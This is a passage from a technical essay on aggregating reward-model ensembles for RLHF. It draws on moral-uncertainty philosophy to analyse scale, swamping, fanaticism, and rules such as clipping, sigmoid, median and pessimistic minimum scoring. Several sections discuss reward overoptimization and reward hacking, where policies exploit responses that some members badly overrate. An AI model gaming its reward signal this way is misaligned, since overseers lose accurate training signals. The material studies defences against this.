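The margin is also fragile. Had the smaller group chosen B in 98% of its judgments, its gap would be 3.9 and A would win by 0.80 to 0.78, so one more slip of attention per hundred judgments would change the result. Routine data processing can also change it without any rater changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the split as noise. If three raters from the larger group judged each pair independently, and the developer kept the majority's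 choice, the 73% would become 82% and the gap would rise from 1.0 to 1.5. A would then win easily.

This problem is mostly absent when members differ only by random seed. They are trained on the same choices and estimate the same log-odds, so a score gap of 1 means the same thing for each of them. The problem arises when members represent different raters or were trained on data that developers collected or processed differently.

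### The same comparisons, different totals

Even if all raters were equally consistent, so that log-odds measured concern on a common scale, pooled comparisons would not reveal which response gives raters more value in total. The developer observes the share of comparisons that A wins, which is the average of σ(gap) over raters, but a utilitarian wants the average gap. The logistic function flattens large gaps, so the share barely distinguishes strong preferences from much stronger ones. For example, doubling a rater's gap from 3 to 6 raises the chance that they choose A only from 95% to 99.8%.

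The two groups above already supply an example. Together they choose A in 58.6% of comparisons, and their average gap is about 0.12 in favour of B. A population in which every rater has a gap of 0.35 in favour of A also chooses A in 58.6% of comparisons. With only the pooled choices, a developer could not tell these populations apart, even with unlimited data, and the better response for one is the worse response for the other. Halpern and colleagues state the general result. Unless the chance of a choice is a linear function of the gap, pairwise data cannot reliably identify the response with the higher total welfare, even when there are only two responses. (A developer can still limit how much welfare is lost, which is a matter for the section on lotteries and bargaining.)

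Giving each group its own member helps, but it still pools the comparisons within each group. Suppose about 73.5% of the larger group's raters prefer A with a gap of 4.6, and the rest prefer B with the same gap. The group still chooses A in 73% of its judgments, so its reward model has a gap of 1.0, but the average of its raters' own gaps is about 2.2 in favour of A. If each rater has a separate member and each group keeps its total weight, A beats B by 1.73 to 0.92, reversing the earlier result. How finely a developer divides the raters therefore affects the outcome, even if every rater is equally consistent and every model fits its data perfectly.

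### Asking raters for more

Several recent papers propose recovering the missing information from slightly richer data. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of numerical features and each rater by a list of weights on these features, so that a rater's utility is the weighted sum. In this model, if the developer can choose which feature differences to ask about and there are enough raters, a single comparison from each rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

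This is consistent with the impossibility result because the model contains an extra assumption. In its main version, raters always choose the response with the higher utility, so multiplying all of someone's feature weights by ten would change none of their answers. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that every rater's weight vector has length 1. This gives each rater the same total amount of concern, and the developer can infer how they distribute it across features from their answers to many different questions.

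However, one comparison per rater gives no information about inequality. If half the population picks each response, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or the two halves may have strong opposite preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater remove this ambiguity and identify the whole distribution of raters' weights. The second answer shows which opinions go together in the same person, information that is lost when data are pooled. A single graded comparison, in which the rater also indicates whether the preference is strong, achieves the same result if all raters apply the same threshold for "strong".

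Another option is to have raters pick the best of three responses. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others that, under suitable assumptions, such choices identify nearly everything about a population's utilities. They can distinguish populations that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose that in one population all six rankings of responses a, b and c are equally common. In another, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pairwise comparison splits 50-50 in both populations. But when people pick the best of all three, each response gets a third of the choices in the first population, while nobody picks b in the second.

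None of this creates a shared unit. The fixed length in the model of Ge and colleagues is a convention, and works like a structural account of intertheoretic comparison. Suppose two raters care equally about accuracy, but only the second cares about politeness, which matters to her as much as accuracy does. The first has weights (1, 0). The second should have (1, 1), but scaling to length 1 makes this (0.71, 0.71), so her weight on accuracy drops by 29% because she also cares about politeness. The same thing happened to the value of humans in the table on animals. Best-of-three choices reveal more about what each rater wants, but a rater who cared ten times as much about everything and was correspondingly noisier would still make the same choices.

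Response times seem more promising, because they vary with the strength of a preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, a rater accumulates noisy evidence about two responses and decides when the total reaches b or −b. The evidence drifts at a rate v, equal to the difference in utility between the responses. The chance of choosing the first response is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of 2bv. The boundary b represents caution. Choices alone don't reveal v, because a cautious rater with a weak preference can be as consistent as a hasty rater with a strong one.

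A rater with caution b = 1 and preference strength v = 0.5 and a rater with b = 0.5 and v = 1 both choose the first response 73% of the time, but the more cautious rater takes four times as long on average, by the standard formula (b/v) · tanh(bv). Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to its response time so that the average weighted choice is, in expectation, exactly the population's average v, whatever the distribution of preferences. This requires only one choice from each anonymous rater. When b is unknown, they estimate it from how rare very fast decisions are. On simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between payments at different dates, the method matched a version that was given b in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data was used.

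Using response times is a real advance on using choices alone, but it also assumes a common unit. All raters must have the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge is "tantamount to assuming a common temperature in Bradley–Terry", i.e. equal consistency per unit of concern. They discuss adjustments for cases where this fails. Even estimating each rater's boundary separately wouldn't settle the matter, because the model also assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone. If one rater's drift, boundary and noise were all twice as large, both choices and times would be unchanged. A rater working in a second language might have noisier evidence and so appear to care less. Raters may also answer quickly because a question is easy, not because it is important, as when they spot a spelling mistake. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so there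 is little evidence on how much these complications matter for judgments of long texts.

### Choosing an exchange rate

A developer could instead look for common ground, as Tarsney does, by finding pairs of responses whose difference matters equally to all groups and rescaling the members so that they all have the same score gap on those pairs. Correct and dangerously wrong medical advice might be such a pair. Sepielli's difficulty also applies here, since a second pair may imply a different rescaling. The log-odds are also hard to measure when nearly everyone agrees. A gap of 4.6 corresponds to 99% agreement and a gap of 6.9 to 99.9%, and telling these apart takes a few hundred judgments of the same pair.

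Money could also serve as the shared unit. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about combining moral theories, suggests giving a dollar the same value on every theory, but admits this could go badly wrong for theories on which dollars hardly matter. A developer could ask raters what they would pay to get one response instead of the other. Their answers would come closer than consistency does to measuring how much they care, but would also reflect how much money they have.

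Finally, the developer can decide directly how the members' scores compare. Jacob Ross proposed that facts about how theories compare rest on facts about what it is appropriate to do when uncertain between them. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the explanation, since it is appropriate to hedge against a grave wrong because the wrong would be grave. The objection has less force against a developer who is setting a policy rather than trying to discover a moral fact. Such a developer could decide which group should prevail in test cases like the one with the two groups, then choose multipliers for the members' scores to match. One multiplier per member may not fit all the verdicts, and people will disagree about the verdicts. But they would then be disagreeing about how much each group's concerns should count, whereas averaging raw log-odds makes that depend on how consistently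 each group's raters happened to choose.

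## Averaging raw scores: swamping and fanaticism

Members can have very unequal influence even when their scores share a unit. If one member's scores are much further apart than the others', the result is swamping or, in the extreme case, fanaticism. Moral philosophers have examples of both.

### Future people and a forbidden lie

Prior-existence utilitarianism counts only the wellbeing of people who already exist, while total utilitarianism counts the wellbeing of future people just as much. The two views agree about present people, so the natural way to compare them is to give a present person's wellbeing the same value on both. But MacAskill and colleagues count 7 billion present people and expect at least tens of trillions of future ones. Suppose a policy takes one unit of wellbeing from each present person and gives one unit to each of 10 trillion future people. MEC recommends this policy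 to anyone with more than 0.07% credence in total utilitarianism. Someone who follows MEC and is evenly divided between the views would therefore act as total utilitarianism recommends in almost every choice that affects the distant future.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example of fanaticism. An agent is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a near-absolutist view that forbids lying for any benefit smaller than saving 10^100 lives. If both views assign the same value to saving a life, the expected wrong of a lie is a millionth of 10^100, or 10^94 lives. MEC therefore forbids the agent to lie even to save billions of people, because of a view she considers almost certainly false.

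Strict absolutism, on which no benefit could justify a lie, causes a worse problem. If lying is infinitely wrong, any credence in absolutism makes lying infinitely bad in expectation. But the agent should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let people die, which makes refusing to lie infinitely bad in expectation too. And if she has some credence in views on which each option is infinitely right, the expected choice-worthiness of both options is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks MEC". Reward models produce finite scores, so the near-absolutist is the closer parallel.

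### The atomic-test reply

MacAskill and colleagues do not accept swamping as an objection. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would set off a self-propagating fusion reaction in the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. It would have been absurd to conclude that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seems. The calculation should reflect how much is at stake if a hypothesis is true, and MacAskill and colleagues say the same of moral theories. They suspect that the remaining unease about swamping is partly unease about fanaticism. Fanaticism does worry them, but they regard it as a problem for decision theory in general, because tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes cause the same difficulty when the uncertainty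 is about facts.

This reply relies on the stakes being real if the hypothesis is true. If Teller had been right, the planet would have been destroyed. A large score gap in a reward model often doesn't reflect high stakes, even if the raters are right. If a group of raters prefers response a to response b in 99.9% of comparisons, the gap is 6.9. The group may be entirely right that a is better, yet little may depend on the choice, because the gap measures how consistently the raters choose, as the previous section explained.

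The analogy is weaker still when the large gap is an error. Suppose four of five copies that differ only by random seed score a response 1 point above the alternative, and the fifth scores it 20 points below. The mean then favors the alternative by 3.2 points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that such errors average out as the number of unbiased members grows, but with five members a single error of 21 points moves the mean by 4.2. Training also searches for responses with extreme scores, whereas nobody picked Teller's hypothesis out of thousands because it implied such high stakes.

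The reply works best for a member whose scores measure how much people stand to gain or lose. If 10% of users would suffer serious harm from a response that the rest slightly prefer, a utilitarian would want the 10% to prevail. Some people may still think it unfair if the same group prevails on every prompt, but that is a separate objection from the claim that the sum misrepresents the stakes.

### How large gaps arise

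Moderate differences in scale are enough to cause swamping. Suppose two members, A and B, have equal weight and their score gaps between two responses are independent and normally distributed around zero, but B's gaps have five times the standard deviation. The average then favors the response B scores higher on 87% of the prompts where the two disagree. If the developer cuts B's weight to 20% of the total, the figure is still 57%.

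Fanaticism requires larger gaps than swamping does. For a member with 1% of the weight to overrule the rest, its gap must be about a hundred times theirs. Gaps that large could come from training on pairs where raters choose a over b in every comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss for such a pair is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. If even one choice in a hundred favors b, the loss has a minimum at a gap of about 4.6.

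Unwavering raters are like moral absolutists. If a rater always rejects responses that contain a lie, no finite score gap fits those choices exactly. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training or use regularization, which penalizes large values. Suppose they add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap to the loss for a pair on which all raters agree. The best gap is then 3.4 with λ = 0.01, 5.2 with λ = 0.001 and 7.2 with λ = 0.0001. The raters' choices are identical in all three cases, so the apparent stakes depend on a training setting.

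Even without a penalty, the gap between scores grows slowly. If gradient descent adjusts a single gap directly, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as much training adds about 2.3 points. Consistent raters are therefore more likely to cause swamping than fanaticism. Errors on unfamiliar responses can be much larger, because no comparison in the data limits them.

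Such errors may be rare among ordinary responses and still dominate the selected ones. Suppose each of five members independently overrates one response in a thousand by 20 points. An error of this size raises the mean by 4, which is enough to win if the other candidates differ by less than that. Only about 0.5% of responses benefit from such an error, but best-of-n selection finds them:

| Candidates per prompt | Chance that at least one member badly overrates a candidate |
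|---|---|
| 16 | 8% |
| 256 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 99% |

Checking the ensemble's members on a random sample of responses would therefore give little warning of how the ensemble behaves under strong selection. Reinforcement learning searches differently, but it also makes overrated responses more likely.

### Why a low score acts as a veto

Under a KL penalty, the effect of a raw mean has an exact description. If the developer trained against member i alone, the optimal policy would be

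π_i(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". For the weighted mean score, the optimal policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp((c_1 · r_1(x, y) + … + c_n · r_n(x, y))/β).

Since the weights sum to 1, π_base is also the product of its own powers π_base^c_1, …, π_base^c_n. Grouping each power with the matching exponential gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^c_1 · π_2(y|x)^c_2 · … · π_n(y|x)^c_n.

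The policy is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the members' own optimal policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. Because this mean is a product, if any member with positive weight would almost never produce a response, that response is also rare under the combined policy, unless the other members favour it strongly enough to compensate.

Suppose two responses, a and b, are equally likely under the base policy, and an ensemble has five equally weighted members, with β = 1. Four members score a 2 points above b, and the fifth scores it 20 points below. A policy trained on any one of the four would produce response a 88% of the time, and a policy trained on the fifth almost never would. The ordinary average of these five policies produces response a about 70% of the time, but their geometric mean produces it only 8% of the time, because the mean score gap is (4 × 2 − 20)/5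 = −2.4. A smaller β still favors b and strengthens the fifth member's veto. At β = 0.1, the probability of a falls below one in ten billion.

When raw scores are averaged, only the gaps between them matter, so a very high score for one response works as a veto on all its rivals. A wrongly high score is more dangerous than a wrongly low one because the policy converges on the overrated response. A wrongly low score rules out only one response, and other good ones usually remain.

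### Four ways to limit a member's influence

A developer can limit extreme scores before adding them. All the methods discussed here need a reference point, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for one prompt leaves its Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, but it changes the result of any non-linear transformation. The developer can fix this by subtracting the member's score for a reference response to the same prompt. The difference, written s_i below, is positive when member i scores the new response higher than the reference.

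The simplest method is clipping, in which the developer replaces any s_i above a limit M with M, and any s_i below −M with −M. A member with weight c_i can then move the total by at most c_i · M in either direction. Scores within the limits don't change, so a member can still swamp the others if its gaps are several times as large as theirs but smaller than M.

The median ignores the size of extreme scores. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) proves and tests this property for robot controllers that make several overlapping predictions for each moment of a movement. If fewer than half of the predictions are corrupt, their median lies within the range of the sound ones, whatever values the corrupt ones take. On one task, the robot succeeded in 97.5% of trials with two corrupt predictions at a time and 95.5% with three, even though the experimenters chose the corrupt values to move the median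 as far as possible. Pushing the median in the same direction at successive moments did more damage. The proof uses only arithmetic, so it also holds for reward scores. In the example of overrated responses, the median rises by 20 points only if at least three of the five members overrate the same response, which happens about once in 100 million responses. However, that figure assumes independent errors, and reward models share many of their errors.

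The median is especially sensitive to the choice of reference. Suppose three members score responses a and b as follows:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Member 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 3 |

The median raw score favours a, although two of the three members prefer b and the zero points of their scales are arbitrary. If we subtract each member's score for a from its score for b, the differences are 1, 1 and −2, so the median favours b. With two responses, the median difference always favours the one that a majority of members prefer.

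The third method applies the sigmoid σ, the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, to each s_i. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for single reward models under the name Preference as Reward. The transformed score lies between 0 and 1 and is the model's predicted chance that a rater would prefer the response to the reference. A weighted average of these scores across an ensemble is the predicted chance that a rater from a group chosen at random, in proportion to the weights, would prefer the response. A member with 1% of the weight can move this average by at most one percentage point, so fanaticism is impossible.

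Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the sigmoid instead. They call a response "good" on some property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, if a rater would prefer it to the reference, and they want the policy to produce responses that are good on every property. Under the KL penalty, the score that achieves this is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on all of them. If the judgments about different properties are independent, given the response, that probability is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

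log σ(s_1) + log σ(s_2) + … + log σ(s_n).

They illustrate the difference with two responses. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and the other has chances of 45% and 99%. Both have the same total raw Bradley–Terry score. If both start out equally likely and β = 1, using log-sigmoid scores makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as likely as the other. The independence assumption matters when members overlap, because including the same member twice would count a single objection twice.

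The log-sigmoid is almost flat for high scores and almost a straight line for low ones. At s_i = 5 it is −0.007 and at s_i = 20 it is practically zero, so overrating a response further adds almost nothing to the average. At s_i = −20 it is −20, the same as the raw score, so a single member can still veto a response by scoring it very low. This is useful when a safety member recognizes dangerous instructions, but a faulty member or a group whose raters are always consistent can veto responses in the same way.

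### Tests of the remedies

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then optimized policies for either a weighted sum of the raw scores or the sum of the log-sigmoid scores. For the raw sum, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. They used a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, to measure whether a response beat the starting policy's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum did better at every distance from the starting policy. Its advantage at short distances, where there was little overoptimization, suggests that some of the gain came from rewarding responses that had both properties. At long distances, the raw sum's performance declined and the difference became large. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results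 worse.

Fu and colleagues compared several transformations on a single reward model with a 2-billion-parameter policy. After training, another language model compared the policy's responses with the starting policy's. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, the win rates were:

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
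| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The sigmoid clearly did best here, and the log-sigmoid prevented a collapse without improving on the starting policy. Clipping may have failed because its limits moved with the policy's scores; a fixed ceiling on the raw score did help. A stronger KL penalty also helped, so the raw score's collapse was partly due to a weak penalty. Some of the sigmoid's benefit probably comes from more stable training, because it made less difference with a training algorithm that doesn't need a second model to predict future rewards. The experiment used only one reward model, so it can't show how well a transformation settles conflicts between several.

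Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined three reward models in *CSPF*. On their main test, the log-sigmoid combination picked the response that people preferred in 59.5% of pairs, compared with 58.9% for an average of rescaled scores and 60.2% for the best single model. But the pairs were fixed and no policy was searching for errors, so the test provides little evidence about how well an upper limit protects against them.

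The choice of aggregation rule may matter little when the search is short. Afrin and Shihab used five AI judges to select among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. None of the alternative rules they tried selected reliably better or worse solutions than the plain average. The weighted rules scored 0.8 percentage points higher than the average and the best single judge scored 2.5 points lower, but both differences were within the margin of error.

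### When the stakes are real

Limiting large scores also discards information when those scores are right. Suppose members with 90% of the weight score a response 1 point on one side of the reference, and a member with 10% scores it 100 points on the other side. The rules then choose as follows:

| Rule | 90% slightly for, 10% strongly against | 90% slightly against, 10% strongly for |
|---|---|---|
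| Raw mean | Reference | Response |
| Clipping at ±5 | Response | Reference |
| Median | Response | Reference |
| Sigmoid | Response | Reference |
| Log-sigmoid | Reference | Reference |

If the minority member is the only one to notice that a response recommends a fatal dose, the raw mean and the log-sigmoid make the right choice and the other three methods do not. If the score of −100 is an error, the other three are right and these two are wrong. In the last column, only the raw mean chooses the response that the minority member favours, even if that member is the only one to see that the response correctly urges someone to go to hospital. With the log-sigmoid, a member can block a response that the others favour but can't get one chosen that they reject.

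The remedies also differ in how much weight a strong objection needs to prevail. With the scores in the middle column, it needs more than about 17% under clipping at ±5 and more than about 32% under the sigmoid. The median requires a majority. In the introductory case of the act that might cause massive harm to animals, the median would permit the act, as My Favorite Theory does, because the theory on which animals matter has only 49% credence. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports a similar criticism that medians leave out too much information when used to rank AI models.

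The sigmoid hardly distinguishes bad responses from catastrophic ones near its lower limit. A response 10 points below the reference gets 0.00005, and one 20 points below gets practically zero. If one member scores all the available responses far below the reference, it has almost no influence on which one the policy produces. The log-sigmoid preserves this difference, but both transformations flatten differences between responses that a member already scores highly. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a reward model probably can't distinguish a 99% chance of beating the reference from a 99.9% chance. When β = 1, the raw score makes the 99.9% response about ten times as likely as the 99% response, and the log-sigmoid makes it 1.01 times as likely.

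The reference can also change the ranking of two other responses. Suppose an ensemble has two equally weighted members, one scoring a 2 points above b and the other scoring b 3 points above a. The raw mean favours b. Under the sigmoid, b also wins if the reference lies midway between a and b on both scales. But if the second member instead scores a 5 points and b 8 points above the reference, the sigmoid gives them nearly equal values and a wins, even though each member's score gap between a and b is unchanged.

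Philosophers have found similar problems with bounded values. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must decline attractive trade-offs and let rankings depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds fanaticism more plausible than these consequences. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) argues that bounds don't rescue MEC anyway. On total utilitarianism, one more happy life adds the same value however many there already are, so the theory's values have no upper limit. Even if an agent adopts a different theory with bounded values, total utilitarianism can still dominate her choices as long as she has some credence in it.

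A developer has more freedom, because the aim is a good training signal, not a faithful statement of each member's values. When members differ only by random seed, limiting their scores mostly removes error, and the sigmoid or the median (with a reference for each prompt) is reasonable. Baker's objection applies again when a member represents people who have a great deal to lose. The developer then needs evidence about the harm itself, since a score of −100 can come from a real danger, unwavering raters or a fault in the model.

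## Taking the lowest or a pessimistic score

A developer who worries mostly about overrated responses can let the least favourable members decide. Under worst-case scoring, the ensemble's score is the lowest that any member gives:

R_min(x, y) = min_i r_i(x, y).

Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R_λ(x, y) = mean_i r_i(x, y) − λ · var_i r_i(x, y),

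where the developer chooses λ. Suppose four of five members score a response 0 and the fifth overrates it by 20. The mean is 4 and the minimum is 0. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score is 4 − 32 = −28, far below that of a response that every member scores 0.

### Experiments on overrated responses

Coste and colleagues tested both rules on language models in 2023. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, so they could measure true quality at any point. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then fitted ensembles of five much smaller reward models and optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against them.

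With best-of-n selection, all three ways of combining scores beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, true quality eventually fell when responses were selected by the mean, but the two cautious rules showed no decline even at 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty, β = 0.01, to stop overoptimization completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and its final policy was noticeably worse. Training against the mean evidently finds responses that some members overrate, since with noisy labels disagreement among the members rose about 2.5-fold during this training, but only about 20% with a variance penalty.

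Later work supports using ensembles more clearly than it supports taking the lowest score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced overoptimization with a single reward model that has three output layers, which requires far fewer computing resources than three separate models. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the benefit with ten small models, but it averaged their scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses one reward model instead of an ensemble. It checks whether perturbing the model's parameters could make a response that scored above the average of the other responses fall below it.

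All these methods need a measure of uncertainty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, a condition that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states for best-of-n selection. Errors that all members share violate this condition because they cause no disagreement. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a single model supplied the true standard, so all disagreement between members was due to error. Their results therefore don't show how these methods work when members represent people with different values.

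### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one expression. Imagine an adversary who wants the ensemble's score to be low and may replace the weights c_i with other weights q_i. Moving the weights costs the adversary β · KL(q ‖ c), so the score becomes

R_pess = min over q of [q_1 · r_1 + … + q_n · r_n + β · KL(q ‖ c)].

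The algebra is the same as for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is to make q_i proportional to c_i · exp(−r_i/β), which shifts weight towards the members with low scores. Substituting this back gives

R_pess = −β · log(c_1 · exp(−r_1/β) + … + c_n · exp(−r_n/β)),

or −β log E[exp(−r/β)] for short. If β is very large, moving the weights is too expensive and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the scores follow a normal distribution. Uncertainty-weighted scoring is therefore the normal case, with λ = 1/(2β).

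If four of five equally weighted members score a response 2 and the fifth scores it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2.

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any member, which no adversary could achieve by moving weights. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a single low outlier can dominate the exact formula when β is small. They also use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, though they say the two need not match. The two probably should differ, because at the penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, whereas the reported experiments used values such as 0.1 and 0.5.

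The formula shows what each rule assumes, but not how much caution is right. Hahami and colleagues show that a different derivation, based on a Bayesian average over uncertain rewards, reverses both signs and so raises the score of a response on which members disagree. They choose the pessimistic version to prevent a policy from exploiting errors, which is a good reason only to the extent that the disagreement comes from errors.

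### Levels as well as gaps

The pessimistic rules require members' scores to share both a unit and a zero, while a weighted mean requires only a shared unit. Subtracting 10 from all of one member's scores leaves its Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, but that member now gives the lowest score to almost every response, so the minimum is almost always its score. In the exact formula, the subtraction is equivalent to multiplying the member's weight by exp(10/β), or about 22,000 when β = 1, before rescaling the weights.

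Variance has a similar problem. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, since models whose scores differ only by a constant agree on every comparison. Afrin and Shihab show that putting each judge's scores on a common overall scale doesn't remove the problem, because the constants can still differ from prompt to prompt.

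Subtracting each member's score for a reference response, as in the previous section, gives all members the same zero point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does something similar for a training method that has no separate reward model. It derives a score from each of several policies and centres these scores for each prompt before taking the minimum. Either method is probably adequate when members differ only by seed, but when they represent groups of people, choosing the reference also means choosing what counts as being badly off.

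### A small weight and a very low score

Pessimism has a different effect when members disagree about values. Suppose a member with weight 0.001 scores a response −20, the other members score it 0, and β = 1. The mean is −0.02 and the minimum is −20. The exact pessimistic score is

−log(0.999 + 0.001 · exp(20)) ≈ −13.1.

Once the exponential term dominates, the pessimistic score is roughly r_i + β · log(1/c_i), which here is −20 + 6.9 = −13.1. The score therefore depends linearly on the stakes but only logarithmically on the member's weight. If the member's score falls from −20 to −40, the pessimistic score also falls by 20, whereas halving the member's weight raises it by only 0.7. To bring the pessimistic score up to −1, the developer would have to cut the weight to about four billionths.

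A second response gets a score of 0 from the small member and −13 from all the others. Its pessimistic score is about −13.0, so it ranks above the first, although members with 99.9% of the weight give it a much lower score.

The next table shows how low one member's score must be to block a response that all the other members score 1. The alternative is a response that every member scores 0, and β = 1.

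| Member's weight | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Exact pessimistic score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | any loss |
| 1% | 99 | 12 | 4.2 | any loss |
| 0.1% | 999 | 43 | 6.4 | any loss |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 1,412 | 13.4 | any loss |

A group with 0.1% of the weight could thus block the response just by being very consistent, since agreement in 99.9% of comparisons produces a gap of 6.9. The pessimistic formula also makes the fanaticism worse in the earlier example of the near-absolute ban on lying. MEC divides the wrong of a lie by a million, while the pessimistic formula subtracts only about 14 lives from it if β is the value of one life.

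A very high score from the small member barely raises the pessimistic score. If that member scores the response +20 instead of −20, the pessimistic score is only 0.001, and it would not rise above that even if the member's score were a million. So the formula protects well against an overrated response but gives great power to any member that scores a response very low. It also strengthens the veto that a raw mean already gives under a KL penalty. In the earlier example, where one strongly opposed member cut the probability of response a to 8%, the pessimistic formula lowers it to about one in 100 million, with b as the reference and β = 1.

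The variance penalty has a further fault when members represent people. In the example that opened this section, one member's score of 20 lowered the ensemble's score from 0 to −28. The penalty is merely severe if that score is an error, but if a fifth of users would really gain 20 points and nobody would lose anything, the rule rejects an improvement because the benefit is unequal. Moral philosophers make the same criticism of equality, which they call the levelling-down objection.

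### Training for the worst-off group

The same formulas are also used as rules of fairness. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, among the welfare functions that favour equality. Here a low score means that the policy serves some people badly, rather than that there may be an error.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to groups of raters. They prove that a single reward model must fit a group worse the more distinctive the group's preferences are and the smaller its share of the data. Their alternative follows the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. With r_u as the reward model of group u, the policy should maximize

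min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

If the groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models and repeats. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average score and trains the policy on that group's reward model. Because the method compares averages, a group can still get terrible responses to some prompts if it gets good responses to others.

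The main experiment used GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of groups with different preferences. A single reward model trained on ten times as many raters from one group as from the other predicted the smaller group's choices only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained policies with the starting model on 50 prompts. Each cell below gives the win rates for the two groups in a pair:

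| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Max-min training seems to have used equal groups, so the middle row is a fairer comparison than the last. The smaller groups' gains look large against the last row, but they range from under 1 point to 8 against the middle row. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is stronger evidence that pooling unbalanced data harms a minority than that taking the minimum helps.

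Max-min training also needs enough data from the group it is meant to protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment on film reviews and found that the minority needed about 20% of the data to approach parity with the majority. Their method uses the whole dataset to learn features common to all groups, then fits only the last layer separately for each group. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, this raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for training on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, the method helped a minority with 10% of the data or less but did worse than ordinary max-min training at 15% and 20%, so sharing features apparently helps only when a group has little data of its own.

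### Who counts as worst off

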